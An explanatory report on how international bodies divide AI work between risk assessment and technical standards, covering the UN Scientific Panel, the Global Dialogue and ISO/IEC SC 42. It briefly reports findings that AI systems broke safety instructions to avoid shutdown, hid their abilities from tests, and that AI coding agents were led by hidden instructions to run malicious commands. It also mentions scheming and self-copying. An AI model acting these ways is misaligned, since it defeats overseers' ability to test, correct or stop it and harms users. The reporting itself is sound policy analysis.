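# How international bodies divide work on AI between risk dialogue and technical standards

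## The international bodies and the two kinds of work they do

At least a dozen international bodies work on artificial intelligence (AI), and they do roughly two kinds of work. Some bring governments and experts together to assess AI's capabilities, benefits and risks. Others write technical standards, which are documents from a recognised standards body that set terms, requirements, processes or test methods. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. The United Nations (UN) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, do mainly the first kind of work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) do mainly the second. This division comes from each body's membership and mandate, meaning the tasks and limits its members have set in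 a founding treaty or later resolutions. No treaty sets out the division itself.

### One question, three kinds of answer

For example, a scientific panel, a dialogue forum and a standards committee have all worked on whether people can keep AI agents under control, and each produced something different. An AI agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, often with little supervision.

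The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is a review of published research by a panel of 40 experts. The panel concluded that current oversight cannot adequately manage the risk of losing control of AI agents. It found that existing safety tests cannot reliably catch a model that hides its abilities or recognises that it is being tested. In laboratory experiments, AI systems had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. In another study, attackers hid instructions in documentation and code that AI coding agents would read, and got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. The panel also found that adding a human reviewer at the end of a workflow, or even at every step, does not automatically improve results. It thought people were better employed on uncertain tasks and those that need ethical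 judgment. It added that nobody has yet turned oversight into a measurable requirement, with concrete expectations about when a person steps in and what that person can undo.

The Panel does scientific assessment, which means that it synthesises existing research and does not run its own studies. Its members decide on the text, and they serve in a personal capacity, so no government instructs them. They defined consensus as broad agreement, so no member had to endorse every point. Their report is not binding. In the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the Panel, states asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive". In practice, the difference can be small. The members ended their pages on agents with a call to mature evaluation standards alongside deployment and to make human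 oversight a measurable objective, which is close to a recommendation.

A few days after the report came out, governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly had made human oversight one of the Dialogue's seven themes, and the UN human rights office and the World Bank prepared a session on it. According to a United Nations transcript, a speaker presenting a Costa Rican proposal argued that agents acting for people or institutions need identities that others can verify, permissions that machines can read, and an effective way to revoke their authority. The speaker cited an Estonian project that is building identity registers for agents, with a public-sector pilot. Costa Rica wanted governments to make progress on shared terminology before the next Dialogue in 2027.

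None of this led to a decision, because the Dialogue is for discussion and has no binding outputs, as Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains. The Dialogue's two co-chairs write a summary. The abstract in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence": the promise of AI for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. It does not mention control of agents, although that was raised in the Dialogue.

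A dialogue forum is a meeting or process in which governments and others exchange views and may agree on a text, but do not write technical specifications. Participants bring national positions and experience, and sometimes a scientific report is also considered. Who decides varies widely. At the Global Dialogue, the co-chairs settle the wording of the summary, while in the OECD or the G7 (a group of seven large advanced economies), governments negotiate the text themselves. The result may be a summary, a declaration, a set of principles or, rarely, a treaty. Only a treaty is binding, and only on the parties that ratify it.

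The standards committee started earlier. It goes by the name SC 42, short for subcommittee 42 of the joint technical committee that ISO and IEC run for information technology. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the parent committee, records that SC 42 agreed in April 2021 to hold a ballot on a project about the controllability of AI systems, and in April 2023 to hold another on "guidance for human oversight of AI systems". The second project has gone through these steps:

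- 21 August 2023: work begins, according to DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, a project page of the German standards body.
- 20 December 2024: the committee opens a ballot on its first formal draft, by the dates in Genorma's *ISO/IEC CD 42105*.
- 24 November 2025: national bodies begin a twelve-week vote on the draft international standard, as ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105*, from the Serbian standards body, shows.
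- 16 February 2026: the public enquiry in Germany closes, by the date in DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025).

The committee's draft treats human oversight as human control and monitoring of an AI system throughout the system's life, in any type of organisation. It offers only guidance, so an auditor cannot fail an organisation for missing a requirement. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes a European committee's draft European standard on human oversight, which includes requirements as well as guidance and is meant mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Such a standard could meet the UN Panel's complaint if its requirements can be measured.

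Technical standardisation starts with project proposals and technical expertise. Experts draft a standard, and the members of the standards body decide on it before it is published. At ISO, those members are national standards bodies, which decide by vote. Like an assessment or a summary, a published standard has no legal force of its own, but companies can build to it, buyers can require it in a contract, and legislators can refer to it in a law. Scientific assessment and dialogue can't be used in these ways, so it makes sense to group them as one kind of work and treat standard-writing as the other.

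### The main bodies

Much of what follows on the bodies' AI work draws on an overview by RTR, Austria's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator.

| Body | Members | Source of mandate | Main AI output | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly processes | 193 states | UN Charter; for the Panel and the Dialogue, resolution 79/325 | Resolutions, the Panel's annual report, the co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue | Not binding |
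| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | 194 states; over 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations | ITU Constitution and Convention; resolutions of its Plenipotentiary Conference | Technical standards; the AI for Good summit | Voluntary |
| UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency | States | UNESCO Constitution | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI; readiness assessments of countries | Not binding |
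| OECD, with the Global Partnership on AI | 38 states; the Partnership also has members outside the OECD, such as India | OECD Convention; decisions of the OECD Council | Recommendation on AI; a definition of an AI system; an incident monitor | Not binding |
| G7 | Seven states, with the European Union (EU) taking part | Agreement among leaders, without a treaty | Hiroshima Process principles and code of conduct for AI developers | Voluntary |
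| G20 | 19 states, the EU and the African Union | Agreement among leaders, without a treaty | AI principles of 2019; leaders' declarations | Not binding |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states; its AI treaty is open to others | Statute of the Council of Europe | Framework Convention on AI | Binding on parties that ratify it |
| ISO | One national standards body per country | ISO's own statutes | AI standards, written with IEC in SC 42 | Voluntary |
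| IEC | One national committee per country | IEC's own statutes | The same joint standards; electrical safety standards that touch on AI | Voluntary |
| Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) | Individuals, companies and other organisations | The association's own constitution and rules | Standards, including some on ethics in system design | Voluntary |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models | Seoul Declaration of 2024 | Common approaches to testing and research | Not binding |

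The ITU uses "Recommendation" for a technical standard, while UNESCO and the OECD use it for a political text addressed to governments. The OECD also calls its recommendations standards, though they contain no requirements that a product could be tested against.

UNESCO works on the ethics of AI, especially in education and culture. Its members adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021, and the agency has since built the Readiness Assessment Methodology to help governments apply it. The methodology is a long list of questions about a country's AI laws, economy, schools, research and infrastructure, some answered with figures and others with descriptions. UNESCO has also written training material for the European authorities that will police AI products under the EU's AI Act. UNESCO and ITU lead the working group through which UN agencies coordinate on AI.

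The G20 writes much less of its own. Its leaders first held a high-level discussion of AI in Osaka in June 2019, where they adopted principles drawn largely from those the OECD had agreed a month earlier. This gave the mostly Western OECD's text much wider backing, because the G20 includes China, India, Brazil and other large countries outside the OECD. Since then, the G20's focus on AI has changed with the country in the chair. Brazil stressed inequality and working conditions in 2024. South Africa set up a task force on AI and data governance in 2025 and launched an "AI for Africa" initiative. The United States took over in December 2025 and has treated AI mostly as a matter of growth, innovation and lighter regulation. The G20 is good at getting leaders to endorse an existing text, but it follows through poorly because its chair changes every year.

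### Why membership matters

Simpson, an engineer at General Electric who chaired an advisory group of the IEEE Standards Association, distinguishes three ways to take part in standards work: as an individual, as a nation, or as an "entity" such as a company, a public body or a charity. A fourth way is the UN's, in which governments sit as governments. Most of the bodies in the table use one of these four.

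The members of the UN General Assembly are states, while the members of ISO are national standards bodies, one for each country. According to an ISO brochure, many of these bodies are part of their government or hold a mandate from it, and others are private. The American member, the American National Standards Institute, is a private non-profit organisation that also runs the secretariat of SC 42. A foreign ministry that negotiates on AI at the UN therefore has no seat of its own in SC 42. It has to work through the national body, where it may be one participant among many companies, and the country's vote there may not match what its diplomats said in New York.

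ITU is a UN agency with 194 member states, and the only UN agency that admits private companies as members. Over 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations have joined. Because states and firms meet in the same body, governments have a more direct role in technical work at ITU than at ISO.

Countries are not members of IEEE. Under the *IEEE Standards Association Operations Manual*, individual members vote on some draft standards and entity members vote on others. Individual membership costs $68 for people who already belong to IEEE and $306 for those who don't. Entity membership costs from $4,200, for small companies, universities and government agencies, to $16,000, for companies with revenue above $500 million. On entity ballots, each entity has one vote, so a university has the same weight as a multinational. On individual ballots, a large company could send many employees,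 each with a vote.

Governments can join IEEE as entities, they are full members of ITU, and in many countries they own or direct the national member of ISO. *AI governance through political fora and standards developing organisations*, a guide for foreign ministries, nevertheless presents the standards bodies as generally closed to policymakers, either because they serve only the private sector or because the work takes more technical knowledge than diplomats have. Government membership shows that the first reason is too strong. The second is more convincing, and it matters most for small and poor countries, which have few engineers to spare for years of committee meetings.

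According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, 163 countries sent delegations to the Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 national bodies as full participants in SC 42, the committee that writes the standards, and 26 as observers. The committee's membership had grown by about 15% in a year, and developing countries made up more than a third of it. Still, well over half the countries with a delegation at the Dialogue had no full participant in SC 42.

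### From the OECD principles to the Global Dialogue

Standards work on AI is slightly older than the intergovernmental texts. SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018.

- **May 2019:** The OECD Council adopts its Recommendation on AI, the first intergovernmental policy text on the subject.
- **June 2019:** G20 leaders adopt AI principles drawn largely from the OECD's.
- **November 2021:** UNESCO's members adopt the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI.
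- **May 2023:** G7 leaders launch the Hiroshima Process on advanced AI.
- **November 2023:** The United Kingdom hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- **December 2023:** ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its use and development of AI.
- **March 2024:** The UN General Assembly adopts its first resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- **17 May 2024:** The Council of Europe adopts the first legally binding international treaty devoted to AI.
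- **21–22 May 2024:** At a summit in Seoul, ten countries and the EU back a network of AI safety institutes.
- **September 2024:** UN members agree the Global Digital Compact, with a promise of a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI.
- **November 2024:** The network of AI safety institutes begins work.
- **August 2025:** The UN General Assembly creates the Panel and the Dialogue, without a vote.
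- **February 2026:** The General Assembly appoints the Panel's 40 members.
- **May 2026:** The EU ratifies the Council of Europe treaty.
- **1 July 2026:** The Panel releases its preliminary report; the first full one is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).
- **6–7 July 2026:** The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets in Geneva.

The UN process has the widest membership and came last, seven years after the OECD principles. The General Assembly excluded military AI from the work of both the Panel and the Dialogue, so neither can address autonomous weapons, which many people would consider the hardest case of keeping machines under human control.

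### A tendency, with many exceptions

Several bodies do both kinds of work, and ITU is the clearest example. It writes technical standards, and in July 2025 it organised its own AI Governance Dialogue with 53 UN entities. Ministers and more than ten thousand other participants took part, from around 170 countries according to *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025). *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that in November 2026, 179 ITU member states agreed on priorities for the coming years, which again include AI. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* lists AI standards among these priorities and also notes unresolved questions about how far ITU's role in internet governance should go.

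The standards committee, SC 42, also does work that involves dialogue. At its first meeting it voted to include societal concerns in its programme, and ISO's management board approved. It also runs free workshops whose stated goal is "to have a dialogue about the AI ecosystem", and several of its projects began with ideas from them. The OECD has done work that closely resembles standardisation. Its members agreed a definition of an AI system, which the EU's AI Act largely follows, and its experts wrote a scheme for classifying AI systems. Standards committees routinely do this kind of terminology work, and SC 42 has its own standard on AI concepts and terms.

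The OECD and SC 42 also overlap on AI incidents, a subject nobody assigned to just one of them. An OECD expert group has defined an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, and a "hazard" as an event in which one could plausibly do so. The OECD monitor sorts news reports by these definitions. SC 42 has added a project on reporting AI incidents.

Political scientists call an arrangement like this a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping international institutions that govern one subject with no single body above them. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, similarly describe AI governance as a "network of networks", which they prefer to a central authority. The bodies keep each other informed. ISO, IEC and ITU circulate lists of new projects, as ISO (2026) did in February, and the OECD, UNESCO and ITU can all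 read SC 42's documents as official liaisons. But if two of these bodies take up the same subject, no third body has the authority to stop either.

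## How scientific assessments of AI are produced for governments

Two international reports now summarise AI research for governments. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN Panel, which produces one, and chairs the other, the International AI Safety Report, which originated at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. In both cases the experts decide the final text without needing government approval, which lets them publish every year. But governments have less of a stake in the findings than they do in climate science, and outsiders have to take more on trust.

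### Choosing the UN Panel

The UN General Assembly laid down the selection procedure in August 2025:

1. The Secretary-General publishes criteria and invites applications.
2. Candidates disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality. Those who win a seat have to keep their disclosures up to date.
3. The Secretary-General recommends 40 people, weighing expertise, discipline, geography and gender, with "due consideration" for anyone a government has nominated.
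4. The General Assembly appoints them for three years.

The call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. It drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. That is about 65 applications for each seat.

The Assembly barred UN employees from the Panel and allowed no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation. The nationality limit probably changed the Panel's membership a great deal. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so a panel picked purely on technical expertise could easily have come mostly from those two countries. The members listed in the United Nations preliminary report come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two each. The affiliation limit stops any one company or university from holding more than two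 seats, but an industry can hold more because people from different companies count separately.

The Assembly had created the Panel without a vote, but the United States requested one on the appointment of its members in February 2026. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 UN members recorded no vote. The American delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and wanted the UN to stick to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role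 at a leading state-owned bank. States voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject only that member.

Only two countries voted against, but one was the United States, which has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters. Two Americans still serve on the Panel because members represent only themselves.

### Writing the report

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The Assembly had asked for one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The Panel then had less than four months to produce a document.

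Bengio explained the method to the General Assembly in June, as recorded in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The Panel as a whole chose seven themes and formed a working group for each. Members ranked the groups and joined those where they thought they had most to offer, but they could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings. Each group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept it on schedule and had no extra say over the content. In April the members met for three days in Madrid, where they settled the scope of the report and set up a small editorial group to take urgent decisions, with at least one volunteer from each working group. Most members had two or three meetings a week. The Panel had not yet consulted outside experts, but Bengio said it might set up a mechanism for doing so.

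The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. Its co-chairs can also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, and the Panel can issue short thematic briefs between annual reports, as it did in September 2026. The next annual report is due in May 2027, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page, in time for the second Dialogue in New York.

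The Assembly's formula "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive" means that Panel members choose findings that bear on decisions governments face and leave out much of the other scientific literature. They can explain what each option would do, but can't tell governments which one to take. For example, the Panel compared open and closed models without recommending either. A developer can do the most to prevent misuse if it keeps a model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model behaves) private, but then outsiders have no control over the model. If the developer publishes the weights, others can adapt the model to local needs, but the developer can do almost nothing about misuse.

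The paper was less careful in its pages on agents and in other places. It said that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and it called a UN-based platform a "promising option" for regular dialogue with AI developers.

### What the Panel found

The report covers seven domains. The table gives one finding from each, with a limit or gap that the Panel itself named.

| Domain | Finding | Limit or gap |
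|---|---|---|
| AI science and trajectories | The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months | Models may have memorised some test answers, so scores may not carry over to new questions |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI helped to screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease | The benefit depended on an existing care network that treated the patients |
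| Economy | Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% in relative terms | Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages |
| Security, systems and environment | On a test of reproducing known software flaws, the best success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year | Scientists poorly understand how far AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic |
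| Human rights, information and democracy | Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and false claims persuaded people as well as true ones | Nobody knows well how effects on individuals add up to effects on a society |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have been victims of sexualised deepfakes | Most studies capture a moment, not the effects over years |
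| Management, governance and reliability | Over 40 types of governance instrument exist, mostly at company level | There is little evidence on whether they work |

To assess capabilities, the Panel relied heavily on benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best models rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. On FrontierMath, which tests mathematical reasoning, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Scores this high cause a problem, because researchers can no longer use a test to compare the leading models once all of them get nearly perfect scores.

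The evidence on computer security is easier to interpret, because a software flaw either exists or doesn't. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. With the help of advanced AI models, it fixed 423 in April 2026. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would have let a remote attacker crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets. The Panel pointed out that attackers could use the same abilities that Mozilla used for defence.

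In Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The Panel concluded that AI systems aren't ready for uses like medicine until somebody has adapted and tested them for the local language and culture.

The Panel expressed the most uncertainty about AI's effect on the economy. One cautious estimate is that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output rises roughly tenfold while wages fall sharply, and labour's share of income drops from around 60% towards zero. The Panel couldn't say whether the gains researchers have measured on single tasks, such as writing or coding, will add up to gains for a whole economy. The range is too wide to be much use to a finance ministry, but economists don't know enough to justify a narrower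 one.

### Evidence that may come too late

Governments that act early may regulate the wrong thing because the evidence is weak, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may already have happened. The Panel calls this the "evidence dilemma", and it also applies to the Panel's own reports. They cite a study of how long a software task AI systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. This length has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, it will grow to about three to six times its starting value in the ten months between the preliminary report and the next annual one. METR, the evaluator that developed the measure, has since put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026).

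The Panel thought the dilemma was "serious but not insurmountable" and described three ways to get evidence sooner. Evaluators can give models realistic tasks instead of quiz questions. Researchers can look for dangerous behaviour inside a model, for example by training a second program to judge from the model's internal activity whether it is being honest. Companies and governments can keep watching a system after its release, through incident reports and anonymised data on how people use it. But realistic tests cost a lot to build, looking inside a closed model requires the developer's permission, and nobody can monitor all the copies of a model with public weights.

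Even if all three worked well, someone would still have to decide how much evidence is enough to act on. That is a policy judgment, which the Panel's mandate doesn't allow it to make. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, isn't under that restriction, and he urged leaders to use the report to act together "without delay", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

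### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at the Bletchley Park summit commissioned the other report, the *International AI Safety Report*. Its writers first produced an interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, and then a full edition in January 2025, before a summit in France. For the current edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one adviser (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Over 100 experts contributed, and they had full discretion over the content. Nominating advisers gives governments a larger role than they have in the UN Panel's work once its members are appointed, but they don't approve the final report.

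The International AI Safety Report has a narrower scope than the UN Panel. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks are emerging and how to make it safer. The UN Panel also covers systems built for one task, such as reading eye scans, and looks at how AI can help schools, clinics and farms.

The safety report can record disagreements among experts. The clearest example is loss of control, in which people can no longer steer or stop an AI system. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) draws on the January 2025 edition to explain that experts disagree about how likely or how near this is, while some believe it could lead to "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity". That edition also listed capabilities that would make loss of control more plausible, including scheming, persuasion, hacking and the ability of a system to copy itself without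 help. This is useful because a government that doesn't know which experts to believe can still find out whether these capabilities are appearing.

The UN Panel did less of this. Its members didn't mark which points they had argued over on the way to their broad consensus.

The UN report repeats several findings from the 2026 safety report and cites it as the source. One is that new training techniques, and extra computing power while a model is answering, keep raising capabilities. Another is that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad well before many experts had predicted. The Panel also takes from the safety report the evidence dilemma and the point that, without independent assessment, the public largely has to rely on developers' goodwill for assurance that models are safe. Agreement between the two reports therefore doesn't always mean that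 two groups reached the same conclusion independently.

### What line-by-line approval would add

Governments are much more closely involved in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke explains that governments help define the IPCC's questions, experts assess the evidence and write the reports, and governments then review the drafts and approve a summary for policymakers. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) notes that governments approve this summary line by line. A plenary of all member states also decides the IPCC's rules, including those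 on conflicts of interest.

Line-by-line approval of a summary helps secure governments' acceptance, because a government that has agreed to every line can't easily dispute the science in a negotiation. Its officials will also have read the text very closely, which few people do with UN reports. Oweke thinks that bodies of this kind can lead to collective action when they balance science and politics well, and that scientific findings produced in complete isolation from governments can become irrelevant to them.

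The drawback of this process is that it is slow. A climate assessment takes six to seven years, and one by a similar UN-linked body for biodiversity takes about three. If governments had begun a six-year assessment of AI in late 2020, it would be coming out now, and they would have set its questions two years before ChatGPT was released. Oweke adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

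Requiring every government to agree to each line of a report might not work at all for AI, because the United States could block any report from a panel it had voted against. A say over the text seems unlikely to have changed its vote, since its delegate objected to the UN taking on the subject.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a compromise in which an advisory council would review the annual report and could add footnotes with dissenting opinions. The council could change the wording by a two-thirds majority, and could approve the whole report by the same majority if it couldn't reach consensus. This would have given governments some part in the report without letting any single member hold it up. The General Assembly's resolution did not include such a step.

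Scientists still face pressure to water down a report when governments are left out. Ressa told the General Assembly that when 40 scientists have to agree, "you build toward the center", and that states should treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The Panel therefore has some of the drawbacks of approval by consensus, without any government signing the report. Leaving governments out still looks like the better choice in a field that changes this fast. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the report's true value lay in how quickly experts from different countries and disciplines had agreed on core issues.

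### Independence from states and from industry

The most detailed criticism of the Panel came from Tucker, Dignum and three other researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, a week after its report. They argue that the Panel asks for trust without showing how it secures its independence from states or industry. They do not oppose the idea of a panel; Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that first recommended one.

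The UN has a fairly good answer to the question of whether governments filter what the Panel publishes. It states that the Panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", and members have promised not to take instructions from any government. The editors who helped with drafting came from the United Nations University but reported to the Panel on content.

This independence was a political choice. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to be able to give the Panel administrative guidance through some formal link, and to have a greater role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. States also preferred a secretariat drawn from many agencies to one run by the UN's own digital office. That office coordinates the secretariat anyway, though with staff from ITU, UNESCO and other agencies. Tucker and colleagues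 want a firewall between the office and the scientific work, because the office has its own policy aims. The governments the Panel writes for still have a stronger form of influence, since the General Assembly may decide in its 2027–28 session whether the Panel continues.

The doubts about industry are harder to answer. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The Panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund that originated in technology wealth. Tucker and colleagues found no donation amounts, donation conditions or declarations of individual members' interests in the report, but stressed that this is not evidence of capture.

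Members must disclose their interests to the UN, but the Assembly didn't require anyone to publish the disclosures. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the climate panel keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. The Assembly created no committee that could act on a disclosure, for example by keeping a member out of a discussion, and this is a bigger gap than the lack of publication. Tucker and colleagues want such a committee, along with published declarations and pooled funding that no single donor could tie to a particular report.

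The issue came up again in September, when a British news outlet published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). Ahmed alleged that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose models the Panel assesses. According to the headline, the UN has acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Public declarations would let readers check such an allegation.

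Another complaint is that outsiders don't know how the Panel settles disagreements. Oweke recounts that the General Assembly left the rules of procedure to the Panel's members because governments couldn't agree on detailed ones. When the Assembly appointed the Panel, the United Kingdom urged members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish the result. In his June briefing, Bengio explained who meets whom and how often, but not what counts as consensus or what happens to a minority view. Tucker and colleagues ask for rules on both, and for standard wording to show how confident the Panel is in each finding. This is their most convincing point, and acting on it would take little effort.

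Their criticism of the Panel's priorities is less convincing. They argue that the Panel emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covered much less thoroughly the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. But most of the eight sections summarising the Panel's evidence deal with other subjects, including unequal access, neglected languages, disinformation and children's rights. The emphasis they object to is stronger in the publicity. On its web page, the Panel's "central warning" is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities, and many people will read only that.

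Another objection concerns the Panel's definition of AI. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that it describes systems that perceive, learn and act, but leaves out the people who design and train them. Salvaggio worries that policies based on the report will leave them out too. Salvaggio acknowledges that the Panel says elsewhere that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. But other bodies are most likely to copy the definition, so the omission may still matter.

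### Evidence that companies keep to themselves

The Panel can only summarise existing research, and some of the best evidence about advanced models is never published. Private firms built 91% of the notable AI models of 2025. According to the United Nations report, developers design most of the safety evaluations of their own models, and government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share.

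Tucker and colleagues accuse the Panel of inconsistency because it warns about companies assessing themselves, but bases its claims about capabilities on evidence from developers or people close to them. The criticism is partly fair, since the Panel's account of AI finding software flaws relies largely on Anthropic's publications about its own model. But the benchmark figures come mostly from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects them, and the task-length estimates come from METR. Neither develops frontier models, although both depend on the models that companies make available.

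Leaving out company evidence would make the reports worse. In 2026, it would have meant saying little about the jump in hacking ability until outsiders could confirm it, which is an example of the evidence dilemma. It would be better for the Panel to state where each piece of evidence comes from and how it has allowed for the source, as Tucker and colleagues suggest. Members who work at AI companies can't supply the missing evidence, because they can hardly publish what their employers keep confidential.

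The Panel suggested giving trusted evaluators deeper access to models, since some checks for dishonest behaviour require a view of a model's internal activity. It has no power to demand this access. AI safety institutes are better placed because they test models themselves, sometimes jointly, and don't have to wait for published results.

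## How government forums turn discussion into agreed text

Experts can publish an assessment without any government's approval. A joint text by governments is harder to produce because someone has to draft it and the forum needs a way to handle objections. Forums on AI do this differently, which affects what they produce. At the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, two ambassadors write the summary and governments don't negotiate it. In the G7, any of the seven members can hold up a sentence. A government that dislikes the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety from November 2026, can decline to sign it.

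### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN General Assembly set up the Dialogue to discuss cooperation on AI, aiming to use AI for the Sustainable Development Goals and to close the digital divides between and within countries. The Assembly listed seven themes. On the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, the organisers proposed grouping them into four clusters.

| Cluster | Themes from the resolution |
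|---|---|
| Opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications |
| Bridging AI divides | Gaps in capacity; open-source software, open data and open models |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Development of such systems; compatibility of different countries' approaches to governance |
| Human rights | Human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight |

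No theme deals specifically with the most advanced models. Delegations that want to discuss losing control of them have to do so under safe AI or human oversight, but those seeking computing power and training have their own cluster. This is unsurprising, since developing countries are a large majority in the Assembly.

For each session, the President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write the summary, which gives them more influence over the result than any single government has. The co-chairs for 2026 were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. IT-Online (2026) reported that Tammsaar hoped Geneva would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where states signed the UN Charter in 1945.

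Consultations began in January 2026 and drew about 1,600 written contributions, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a transcript of the opening session. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments put capacity-building first in these consultations, while most other groups put safety first.

Delegations from 163 countries then came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to the United Nations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives a figure of more than 170, and some writers refer to all 193 UN members, who were free to attend. According to CADE, over 60 ministers took part, as did more than 1,000 organisations from industry, civil society, universities and elsewhere.

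Two days is very little time for that many people. According to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the UN's scientific panel had an hour on the first morning to present its report, and governments had two hours for speeches. Governments had another hour and a half on the second afternoon, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of that session. Those three and a half hours are enough for about 70 three-minute speeches. The clusters on opportunities and on AI divides met at the same time, so a country with only one delegate had to choose between them.

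The United States took part at working level, and a White House adviser spoke in favour of AI adoption and economic growth. The EU's speaker wanted countries to start from independent science that they could all trust, and warned them not to compete by lowering their standards. The format gave speakers little chance to respond to each other. On the second afternoon, the chair resumed the previous day's speakers' list with the German digital minister. Five coalitions of civil society groups made a similar complaint in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), noting that governments and everyone else had limited opportunities to engage directly with each other.

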